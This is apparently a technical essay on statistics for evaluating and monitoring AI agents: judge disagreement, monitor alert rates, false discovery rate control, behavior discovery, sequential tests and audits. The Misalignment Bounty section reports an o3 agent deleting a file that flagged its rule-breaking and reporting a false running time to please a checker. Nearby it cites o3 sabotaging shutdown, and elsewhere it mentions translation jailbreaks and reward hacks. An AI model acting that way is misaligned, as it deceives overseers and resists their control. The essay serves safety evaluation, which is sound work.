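The three judges agreed completely when each request was sampled once, but disagreed widely when each was sampled 100 times. The keyword check flags any response that contains no refusal phrase from its list, so it also flags incoherent text. If 4% of responses to every request contained none of these phrases, the check would have roughly an even chance of flagging all 50 requests with 100 responses each, and a 13% chance of flagging none of them with one response each. An evaluator who compared the judges only on single responses could easily miss such a difference.

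An informal manual review put the true figure at about 42%, close to Qwen3's, but the reviewer had no fixed criteria. The judges also differ in what they count as success, so the gaps between their figures are not all due to error.

Judges can also make the same mistake repeatedly. In another of the experiments, an attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, and software translated the responses back into English. The keyword check put this attack's success rate at 96.0%, while Qwen3 put it at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had translated the request instead of answering it. Requiring more flags would not remove an error like this, because it recurs on nearly every attempt.

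As with uneven misbehavior rates, a judge's mistakes affect fewer tasks if they are concentrated in a few of them. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of attempts on a tenth of tasks, and none elsewhere, has an average error rate of 1%. Over 100 attempts per task, it would wrongly flag at least one attempt on about 10% of tasks, compared with 63% if the same errors were spread evenly.

### Alerts from a monitor

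The same problem affects monitoring in deployment, where there are far more attempts and misbehavior is usually much rarer. Suppose an agent makes a million attempts, 100 of which are misbehaviors. A monitor that detects 90% of misbehaviors and wrongly flags 1% of clean attempts will raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real.

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
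|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent monitors that must agree, each with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Perfect detection hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, because nearly all the alerts come from the 999,900 clean attempts. A second monitor helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, bringing the share to 45%. If it repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms, the share is only 1.6%. Two copies of the same model with slightly different instructions could well share that many mistakes.

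The monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 coding tasks replayed with GPT-6 Astra. Its false alarm rate must have been low, since a rate of 1% would have produced over 500 flags. But a rate of 0.06% would have produced about 33 flags even if the model had done nothing wrong, so the only way to tell how many of the 34 tasks involved real misbehavior is to examine them.

Subtracting the expected false alarms from the total doesn't work well either. If *p* is the true rate of misbehavior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of attempts that the monitor flags is

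$$\text{flag rate} = d\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{d - f}$$

Nguyen and colleagues use the first equation for judges. With the numbers above, the second gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the evaluator believes *f* is 0.9% when it is 1%, the estimate is 12 times too high, and if they believe it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. When misbehavior is much rarer than false alarms, the evaluator must know the false alarm rate almost exactly for the correction to work.

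### Benjamini–Hochberg

In the first row of the table, the monitor flags only 1% of clean attempts, as intended, but 99% of its alerts are false. This 99% is a false discovery proportion, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to limit its average, the false discovery rate (FDR).

Suppose an evaluator tests ten behaviors and will accept an FDR of 10%. For each behavior, the null hypothesis is that it occurs in at most 1% of attempts. The p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the procedure, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.10 × 1/10, the second with 0.10 × 2/10, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and reports the behavior it belongs to and all those with smaller p-values.

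| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.0143 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.0200 | 0.06 |

At the same 10% level, Benjamini–Hochberg gives five findings, Holm's method three, and Bonferroni's correction two. Benjamini–Hochberg allows five because, with ten tests, a cutoff of 0.030 would let through at most 10 × 0.030 = 0.3 false findings on average. Five behaviors passed that cutoff, so about 6% of them should be false, which is within the 10% allowed.

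The 10% is an average over many such evaluations, so all five of these findings could still be wrong. If none of the ten behaviors exceeds its limit, every report is false, so the false discovery proportion is 0 or 1 and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient than Bonferroni only because some of the findings are probably real.

As a result, adding real but trivial findings can cause the procedure to report doubtful ones. Suppose the sixth p-value were 0.08 instead of 0.2. The procedure would not report that behavior, because the threshold for the sixth p-value is 0.06. If the evaluator added 20 behaviors the agent is already known to show, with p-values near zero, the threshold would rise to 0.10 × 26/30, or 0.087, and the procedure would report the doubtful behavior. The FDR would still be at most 10%. An evaluator should therefore choose the list in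 advance and leave out known behaviors.

### E-values and dependent behaviors

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the p-values are independent, or under a particular kind of positive dependence, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Tests of an agent may satisfy neither condition, because some behaviors exclude others. For instance, an agent that stops to ask for permission can't also delete the files in that attempt. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction works under any dependence. It divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 2.9 for ten tests. In the example, this reduces the number of reported behaviors from five to two.

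*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this correction by using a different measure of evidence. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money someone would have after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor will end up with $20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed $1.

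For an agent, one such bet compares a misbehavior rate of 3% with the null hypothesis of 1%. Each misbehavior multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each clean attempt multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, and at lower rates it is less than 1. Four misbehaviors in 100 attempts give an e-value of about 11, which is below the 20 needed to meet the usual 5% threshold. The p-value for the same data was 1.8%, which meets it. E-values are more flexible than p-values, but they give weaker evidence from the same attempts.

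The e-BH procedure sorts *K* e-values from largest to smallest and rejects the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th e-value satisfies

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

With ten behaviors and a 10% limit, an evaluator needs one e-value of at least 100, two of at least 50, or five of at least 20. These thresholds keep the average false discovery proportion within the limit. If the procedure rejects *R* hypotheses, each one has an e-value of at least *K*/(*αR*), so each false rejection adds 1/*R* ≤ *αe*/*K* to the false discovery proportion. The average of *e* for a true null hypothesis is at most 1, so each contributes at most *α*/*K* on average, and all of them together contribute at most *α*. This holds even if the e-values depend on one another, because averages add regardless of dependence.

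E-BH can be very conservative. A common formula converts a p-value into an e-value by computing *κp*^(*κ*−1), where *κ* is a constant between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses in advance. Whatever the choice of *κ*, e-BH would report none of the ten behaviors in the example. Wang and Ramdas note that if the only way to get e-values is to convert valid p-values, e-BH will usually have no more power than Benjamini–Hochberg. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that the actual FDR is often far below the limit, which reduces power. E-BH makes more sense when the dependence is complicated, or when the evaluator uses earlier results to choose what to test next.

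### Examples and patterns

The analysis so far assumes a fixed list of behaviors, but evaluators often search for new ones. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a public search that Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran in August and September 2025. Contributors submitted a prompt and a software environment in which an agent might misbehave. The organizers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each environment, had a language model judge the logs, and then reviewed the examples themselves. They received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine.

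In the winning entry, the agent had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle without writing any code. It wrote a program anyway. When the game detected this and created a file marking the puzzle as invalid, the agent deleted the file. In another entry, the agent had to compare three algorithms and get a high score from a checking script. It read the script, found that it rewarded a large gap between two of the algorithms, and reported a running time of 5.21 seconds for one that had taken 0.7 seconds.

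These examples show that the agent can behave this way, but nine awards out of 295 submissions don't measure how often it does. The organizers selected for novelty and "viral potential" as well as misbehavior, and contributors could refine a submission until it worked. Someone who runs a prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing, at least once, a behavior that occurs in 2% of attempts. Even without refinement, if each of 295 prompts had a 3% chance of causing misbehavior, running each once would produce about nine cases on average.

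Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming an agent this way differs from finding unprompted misbehavior, and they did not test variations of the prompts. They also cite a result that comes closer to a pattern, in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. To establish a similar pattern from a bounty entry, an evaluator would have to specify the behavior and a range of prompts, then run new attempts. The original transcript can't count as evidence because it is the reason for running the test.

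### DISCO

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind turn this search for patterns into a testing problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They define a behavior by a null hypothesis about a model, such as "when asked to summarize a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time". A discovery is a rejected null hypothesis. A search method gets a fixed number of queries to the model and returns a list of discoveries. The goal is to make as many true discoveries as possible while keeping the FDR below a limit.

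The first five methods tested were existing kinds of search, all run by language models. One asks the target model about its own behavior, two send queries across a fixed set of topics, one looks for edge cases, and one runs an investigation and keeps a research log. None performs a statistical test. Their false discovery rates were roughly 0.4 to 0.95, so in the worst cases almost everything they reported was false.

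Next, Madras and colleagues gave each method half of its queries for the search and used the other half to test what it found, then made the final selection with e-BH. This brought the FDR down to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since only half the queries go to the search. They suspected that e-BH also contributed, because it needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search begins. If the limit is 50 and the search tests only ten, making five discoveries at a 10% FDR requires an e-value of at least 100 for each. With a limit of ten, each would need only 20.

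Using the number of hypotheses actually tested would solve this, but the proof would no longer hold. Suppose a harmless behavior gets a high e-value by luck. The searcher may then spend more queries on it and test fewer other hypotheses. The lucky e-value could therefore lower the threshold it has to pass, making a false report more likely.

DISCO, the method they propose, restricts what the searcher can see so that the lower threshold is safe to use. It works in rounds:

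1. A language model picks a behavior to test, either a new one or one that it has tested before.
2. It sends a batch of queries to the target model, and a statistical test turns the outputs into a p-value.
3. The software converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the behavior's running total by it. With *κ* = 0.5, a batch with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5.
4. The software freezes the behavior once its total reaches 50 or it has had three batches.
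5. When the queries run out, e-BH selects the discoveries, using the number of behaviors actually tested.

When choosing what to test next, the language model sees only which broad range each total falls in, and never the outputs. The number of behaviors tested can then depend on a false lead's evidence only through those ranges, and simulation can measure how much this matters. The result is a bound on the FDR:

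$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha E_A + \bar K P_H$$

Here *P*_H is the chance that a behavior with a true null hypothesis reaches a total of 50, and *K̄* is the maximum number of behaviors the search could test. *E*_A is the largest average total, after any permitted number of batches, for behaviors with a true null hypothesis that stay below 50. For a 5% limit and typical settings, the bound ranges from 4.6% to 11%. The researchers can run e-BH at a stricter level to compensate.

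They mostly used a second version of the guarantee, calculated after the search from the number of behaviors tested. It holds unless the total for some true null hypothesis reaches 50, which had about a 3% chance of happening on average. Including that chance raises the overall bound for a 10% limit to about 13%.

The proof also assumes that the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis is known and that each output depends only on its own input. An agent that remembers earlier attempts or edits files that later attempts use would violate the second assumption.

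Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks. They used Gemini, GPT and Claude models to search, and Gemini and GPT models as targets. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find prompts for which a model draws cats of a certain color unusually often. No list of true behaviors exists, so they checked each discovery with 100 new queries.

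| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, uncorrected | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Search in rounds with a preset limit | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Separate test of each behavior, no FDR guarantee | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more real behaviors than the same kind of search with a preset limit. Its FDR was far below the permitted 10%, so it probably still discards many real behaviors. The last method, which reports any behavior whose e-value passes a fixed threshold, did about as well but has no FDR guarantee. It exceeded the FDR limit in simulations where real behaviors were rare, which is probably the more relevant case for serious misbehavior.

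The gains were also uneven. On a task about mirror images, DISCO and the preset-limit search each found about one true behavior, while the uncorrected investigator found more than two, along with many false ones.

French recipes and orange cats are harmless examples and common enough to show up in a few batches, but misbehavior may be rarer. The simulations used batches of 30 queries. If a behavior occurs 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that three such batches contain no case of it. When that happens, DISCO permanently drops the behavior. A discovery may also hold only for the way the searcher wrote its prompts, and the researchers leave this problem to future work. The method is best suited to confirming fairly frequent patterns, such as a model that often edits its tests when a specification is vague.

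### Limiting the hack share

If accepting an attempt counts as discovering that it is honest, the share of hacks among accepted attempts is also a false discovery proportion. This suggests using FDR control to decide which attempts to accept. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives a method for this kind of problem. The method is now known as conformal selection.

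Applied to an agent, the method needs a score for how honest an attempt looks and a set of past attempts that people have labeled as honest or as hacks. For each new attempt, the null hypothesis is that it is a hack. If *n* is the number of labeled attempts, a simple form of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of labeled hacks that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

Suppose a developer has 999 labeled attempts, including 50 hacks, and a new attempt scores higher than all but four of the hacks. Its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The developer calculates a p-value for every new attempt in a batch and accepts those that Benjamini–Hochberg selects at 5%. The expected share of hacks among accepted attempts is then at most 5%. This holds even if the score separates hacks from other attempts poorly, although the developer then accepts fewer attempts.

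A score that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. In an example from Jin and Candès, only 3% of molecules were active against an HIV target. Their predictions covered the true answer for 90% of all molecules, but about 80% of the molecules selected as active were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selections were still wrong. As with the monitor's alerts, there were so many inactive molecules that errors on them made up a large share of the selections.

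The more attempts the developer chooses from, the more labeled attempts they need. With *n* labeled attempts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). To accept one attempt out of 100 at a 5% FDR, the p-value must be at most 0.0005, so the developer needs at least 1,999 labeled attempts. At a 0.1% FDR, the developer needs at least 99,999.

The labeled attempts must also be exchangeable with the new ones, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which group an attempt came from. Attempts by an old version of the agent or on easier tasks don't meet this condition. If the new attempts are winners of best-of-N, the developer has to label past winners, since ordinary attempts contain fewer high-scoring hacks. If the labels come from the same fallible judge as the score, the method limits only the share of attempts that the judge would call hacks. *Conformal Policy Control*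 (2026) points out that assuming an exchangeable pool of candidates is not natural in some applications, such as designing biological sequences.

That assumption is also unnatural for an agent that revises its work after each test result. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) therefore requires only that whole runs be exchangeable. In each run, a generator makes a series of proposals, and a verifier that takes little compute scores them. The proposals within a run can depend on one another in any way, so the generator can learn to fool the verifier, as long as it did so in the same way in past runs.

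At each round, the method compares the verifier's latest scores with the scores from the same round of past runs in which the proposal was wrong. The new proposal's e-value is its share of the total evidence for being correct, multiplied by the number of proposals compared, including the new one. A version of e-BH for hypotheses that arrive one at a time then decides whether to accept the proposal. If the run stops at the first accepted proposal, the FDR is the probability that this proposal is wrong.

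This also takes a lot of data. The e-value can't exceed the number of proposals in the comparison. If a 5% error limit is split equally over 20 rounds and there is one result to accept, the e-value has to reach 400, which requires at least 399 past failures at that round. Hegazy and colleagues lower this requirement by using a second set of labeled runs to set the thresholds. They tested the method on protein design, where a slower prediction model can supply the labels. For coding agents, the labels would have to come from people or hidden tests.

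Labels may be unavailable when an agent changes a live product and only a noisy experiment can show whether the change helped. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses e-values from such experiments to bound the share of an agent's changes that were correct. In a simple version, each change has one e-value *e* against the claim that it was correct, and the average of max(1 − (*e* − 1)/2, 0) is an upper bound on the correct share. With six changes at *e* = 0.8 and four at 3 or more, the bound is 66%. Like the FDR, this bound holds on average and can be wrong for a particular set of changes. It also can't reveal a hack that corrupts the experiment's measurements.

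### When one error is catastrophic

A false discovery rate of 5% allows a developer to accept no hacks in 95% of batches and only hacks in the other 5%. If each run ends with one accepted result, this rate allows a 5% chance of accepting a hack in each run. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of accepting at least one hack would then be 99.4%. This risk may be tolerable if each hack takes an hour to debug, but not if one could delete a hospital's records.

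The error rate can exceed its limit in a particular case even if the average stays below it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports that, in experiments based on the training records of a DeepSeek model, a simple tuning rule kept the average error rate below its 20% limit but broke the limit at some point during each of ten replications. Some methods instead guarantee that the error rate will probably stay below the limit in the particular case. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one for accepted answers that uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate. *Conformal Policy Control* prefers a guarantee on the average because it is usually less conservative.

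Even the stronger guarantee limits only the share of accepted results that are hacks. A developer who is 95% sure that at most 5% of 100 accepted results are hacks may still have accepted five. If a single hack would be catastrophic, the developer has to limit the chance of accepting any. Keeping that chance to 5% across 100 independent runs means limiting it to about 0.05% per run. With 20 candidates in each run, conformal selection would need at least 39,999 labeled attempts to meet that limit.

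False discovery rates also don't count the misbehaviors that a monitor never flags. The monitor with 90% detection missed 10 of the 100 real cases. If the developer raises the monitor's threshold until half of its alerts are real, and this lowers detection to 40%, the alerts become much more useful to read, but the monitor misses 60 of the 100 cases.

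## Testing while the attempts are still coming in

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance. But attempts finish one at a time, and an evaluator watching the results may stop as soon as they look bad, or keep going until they look good. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Each look at the data is in effect another test, with another chance to cross the significance threshold.

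### How repeated looks break a test

If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 14%, according to a simulation in *Error control*. That is lower than the 23% expected from five independent tests, because these tests share much of their data and their false positives tend to coincide. With ten tests the rate is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Patra and Jha simulated 100 tests and got 37.6%.

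*Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that a false positive is certain if there is no limit on the number of looks at the data. Each time the dataset grows a hundredfold, the earlier results barely affect the test, so it has an almost fresh chance of producing a false positive, and with unlimited data this can happen any number of times.

The same thing happens with an agent that misbehaves in exactly 1% of attempts, the most that the null hypothesis allows. An evaluator who runs 100 attempts and tests once will wrongly reject it 1.8% of the time. If they instead calculate a p-value after every attempt and stop when it drops below 0.05, they will wrongly reject it 11% of the time. A single misbehavior in the first five attempts is enough for them to reject it, because the p-value is then at most 0.049.

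Optional stopping also distorts estimates. Someone who runs an agent until it first misbehaves, on attempt *n*, might estimate the rate as 1/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the average of this estimate is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

If evaluators stop at the first misbehavior and report 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, their average estimate for a true rate of 1% is about 4.7%. Most of the excess comes from a few very short runs. One evaluator in a hundred sees misbehavior on the first attempt and reports a rate of 100%, while the median evaluator stops at attempt 69 and reports 1.4%. The relative bias is larger for rarer behaviors. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about seven times the true rate. To correct the bias, evaluators can continue until the second misbehavior and report 1/(*n* − 1), which is correct on average.

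Clinical trials that stop early have a similar bias. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the treatment had a true effect of 0.35, and each trial could stop at any of ten looks at the data if the result was significant. The significance thresholds were corrected for the number of looks to control false positives, but the average estimate in the significant trials was still 0.53.

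### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposed the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for data that arrive one observation at a time. The test compares two specific hypotheses. After each observation, the researcher calculates how many times more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. Manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War.

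The null hypothesis might be that an agent misbehaves in at most 1% of attempts, and the alternative that it misbehaves in 5%. The evidence starts at 1. Each misbehavior multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each clean attempt by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the evidence reaches 20. Two misbehaviors in five attempts are enough, because 5 × 5 × 0.96³ is about 22.

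| Misbehaviors | Must occur within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 attempts |
| 3 | 47 attempts |
| 4 | 87 attempts |
| 5 | 127 attempts |

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, however long the test runs. Any sequence of results that brings the evidence to 20 is at least 20 times as probable at a 5% misbehavior rate as at a 1% rate. At the 5% rate, the probabilities of all the sequences that first reach 20 add up to at most 1, so at the 1% rate they add up to at most 1/20. At rates below 1%, the evidence is even less likely to reach 20.

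Over 100 attempts, the test compares well with the alternatives:

| Rule | Rejects when the true rate is 1% | Rejects when the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One p-value after 100 attempts | 1.8% | 74% |
| A p-value after every attempt, stopping below 0.05 | 11% | 85% |
| Evidence of 20, checked after every attempt | 2.0% | 69% |

The sequential test has five percentage points less power than the single test. In return, the evaluator has a 42% chance of finishing within 47 attempts if the true rate is 5%, and can continue past 100 attempts if the result is still unclear.

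Wald's full test also has a lower boundary, at which the researcher stops and accepts the null hypothesis. With a boundary of 0.2, the test has at most a 20% chance of accepting the null hypothesis for an agent with a 5% rate. A run of 40 clean attempts is enough to reach that boundary. But this is evidence only against a rate of 5%, and showing that the rate is below 1% still takes 299 clean attempts, by the earlier calculation. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that if one of the two hypotheses is exactly true, no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's.

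The proof doesn't cover rates in between. If attempts are independent, the test still ends at these rates, because chance swings eventually carry the evidence across one boundary or the other. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore goes too far when it states that the test is bound to continue forever. At a true rate of 2.5%, the evidence has no tendency to rise or fall, yet the example test would end after around 100 attempts on average. The more serious problem is that the test often ends with the wrong answer. At a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, the evidence tends to shrink, and it would have less than an even chance of ever reaching 20, even without a lower boundary.

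### Spending the error rate at planned looks

Clinical researchers usually plan a few looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five equally spaced looks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives two standard sets of thresholds that keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
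| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |

Bonferroni's correction would set the significance threshold at 1% for every look, which is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap in the data between looks. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds make it very hard to stop early but leave the last test almost as powerful as an ordinary one. In an evaluation of 1,000 attempts with a 1% limit on the misbehavior rate, the first look comes after 200 attempts, when an agent at the limit would have misbehaved about twice. Stopping at that look would require seven misbehaviors with Pocock's threshold and twelve with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's rule therefore suits an evaluator who wants to halt a dangerous test quickly.

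Alpha spending makes the timing more flexible. The researcher treats the 5% as a budget and chooses a function for how much of it may be gone by the time a fraction *t* of the data is in. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives a function that roughly reproduces Pocock's thresholds:

$$\alpha(t) = 0.05\,\ln\big(1+(e-1)\,t\big)$$

Halfway through, this formula has spent 3.1% and left 1.9% for later looks. If the researcher planned a look at 50% of the data but gets to it at 53%, they put 0.53 into the formula and adjust the threshold. But the timing must not depend on the results, so looking early because the last three attempts were bad would break the plan.

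*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke. The researchers planned to check the results when 25%, 50% and 75% of the data were in. At the first check, after 174 of a planned 690 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the stopping threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling. The estimated benefit hardly changed when they added the 47 patients who had already enrolled but weren't included in that check.

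This approach works well for an evaluation with a fixed budget. In a deployment, nobody knows the total number of attempts, so *t* has no definite value. An evaluation that ends just short of significance has also used up its 5% allowance for false positives, so the evaluator can't just add 500 more attempts.

### E-processes and confidence sequences

In the worked example, the evidence is an e-process, which is an e-value updated as results come in. It is like the money held by a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money by choosing when to stop. So the average value of the e-process is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one that the evaluator picks after seeing the results. The evaluator doesn't need to plan in advance when to check the results, and a second team can continue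 where the first one stopped.

The evaluator can also change the bet as results come in, as long as they fix each bet before seeing the next result. Or they can split the stake, for example by putting half on a rate of 5% and half on 2%, and the total is still a valid e-process. If the true rate is 5%, the smaller stake delays rejection by only about 17 attempts. If the true rate is 2%, the test rejects after roughly 1,000 attempts, whereas with the original bet it would probably never reject.

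To test for safety, an evaluator can reverse the null hypothesis, making it a misbehavior rate of 1% or more, and bet on a rate of 0.1%. Each clean attempt then multiplies the evidence by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each misbehavior divides it by ten. The agent passes after 332 clean attempts, compared with 299 in a test of fixed length. If it misbehaves once, the evaluator can continue the test instead of failing the agent or starting over, and the agent passes after 587 attempts if the other 586 are clean. By contrast, rerunning a failed fixed-length test nearly doubles the chance of passing an unsafe agent.

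A confidence sequence is the corresponding interval. The evaluator runs a separate e-process against each possible misbehavior rate, and the interval contains all the rates for which the evidence against them has never reached 20. With 95% probability, the true rate stays inside the interval throughout the test, so the evaluator can report the interval at any time. One simple construction spreads the bet evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After 300 clean attempts, it gives an upper bound of 2.9%, compared with 1% from the rule of three. After 1,000, the bounds are about 1% and 0.3%. A bet concentrated on low rates would narrow the gap.

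A test that stays valid at any time can have much less power than an ordinary test. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-process kept false positives to 2.2% over the same 100 looks. But with a small real effect and 200 people per group, it had detected the effect in only 21% of studies, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that sample size. By 1,000 people per group, it had detected the effect in 92%. An evaluator who knows how many attempts they will run, and can avoid checking the results early, should use an ordinary test.

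### Auditing that chases weaknesses

Human auditors rarely test at random. They look for a weak spot and then concentrate on it, so any average over their results is meaningless as an estimate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search.

The audit tests two opposing claims. The first is that the system performs above a set threshold on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. The auditor chooses a group, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system will do worse than the threshold. If the evidence against this claim reaches 20, the system fails the audit. The second claim is that after *m* observations the auditor will be sampling only from groups where the system falls short. Rejecting that claim means the system passes. The two claims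 can't both be true, so testing them together needs no Bonferroni correction.

An auditor may need time to find the weak spot, and bets lost before then would weaken the evidence. In the most successful version, the auditor splits the stake across many possible starting times and uses the results so far to estimate the failure rate to bet on.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on an existing program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories but learned to sample mainly from those with low agreement. In simulations with science questions, an auditor given the weak spot from the start needed only 15 to 25 observations.

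The numbers are this small because these failures are common. If a category is 58% accurate and the auditor bets on exactly that figure, the evidence against the 83% threshold reaches 20 after about 20 cases on average. In the example with misbehavior rates of 5% and 1%, reaching 20 takes about 90 attempts. The guarantee doesn't cover weaknesses that affect less than 5% of inputs, and dangerous behavior in agents may well be that rare.

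The reliability of a pass also depends on how well the auditor searches for weaknesses. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the system is sound everywhere if the auditor is certain to find any weakness eventually and *m* is large enough. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before *m* observations.

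### Stopping an attempt partway

The same approach can apply within a single attempt, with each of the agent's steps as an observation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores each step for how likely the attempt is to succeed. The null hypothesis is that the attempt will end with a correct answer. After each step, the software estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in failed attempts than in successful ones, and stops the attempt if this ratio gets too high.

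If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 5%. But the software has to estimate the ratio from past attempts with known outcomes, so it sets the threshold from data too. It records the highest ratio each successful past attempt reached and picks a threshold that few of them exceeded. With the settings in the paper, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful past attempts, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. With fewer, the software never raises an alarm.

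On questions that require combining several documents, with a 40% limit on false alarms, the method stopped 78% of the failing attempts and 31% of the successful ones. Stopping whenever the verifier's own score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of the failing attempts, but also 60% of the successful ones. On mathematics problems, the method saved 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

All these tests concern wrong answers. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest early detection of harmful attempts as a future use, which would need labeled examples of harmful attempts and a verifier that can detect them. False-alarm rates of 30% or 40% would also be hard to accept in everyday work. Even with a 5% limit, false alarms would add up over many attempts, because the limit applies to each attempt separately. For rare and serious misbehavior, a developer may prefer to limit missed cases instead, which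 the method allows if the two hypotheses are swapped.

### A simple threshold does about as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold. They too set the threshold from past outputs with known outcomes. If a threshold would have caused false alarms on a share *R* of *n* safe outputs, it is acceptable for a limit *ε* when

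$$\frac{nR+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

They used the highest acceptable threshold, which limits false alarms on average, and also a stricter version that limits them with high probability.

On mathematics problems, the simple monitors caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator and did so much earlier, about halfway through. One version of E-valuator, which relies on the e-process guarantee, exceeded its 5% and 10% limits with one of the two models, presumably because the ratio it had learned was inaccurate. Neither approach consistently caught more harmful outputs, but the simple monitors were again faster.

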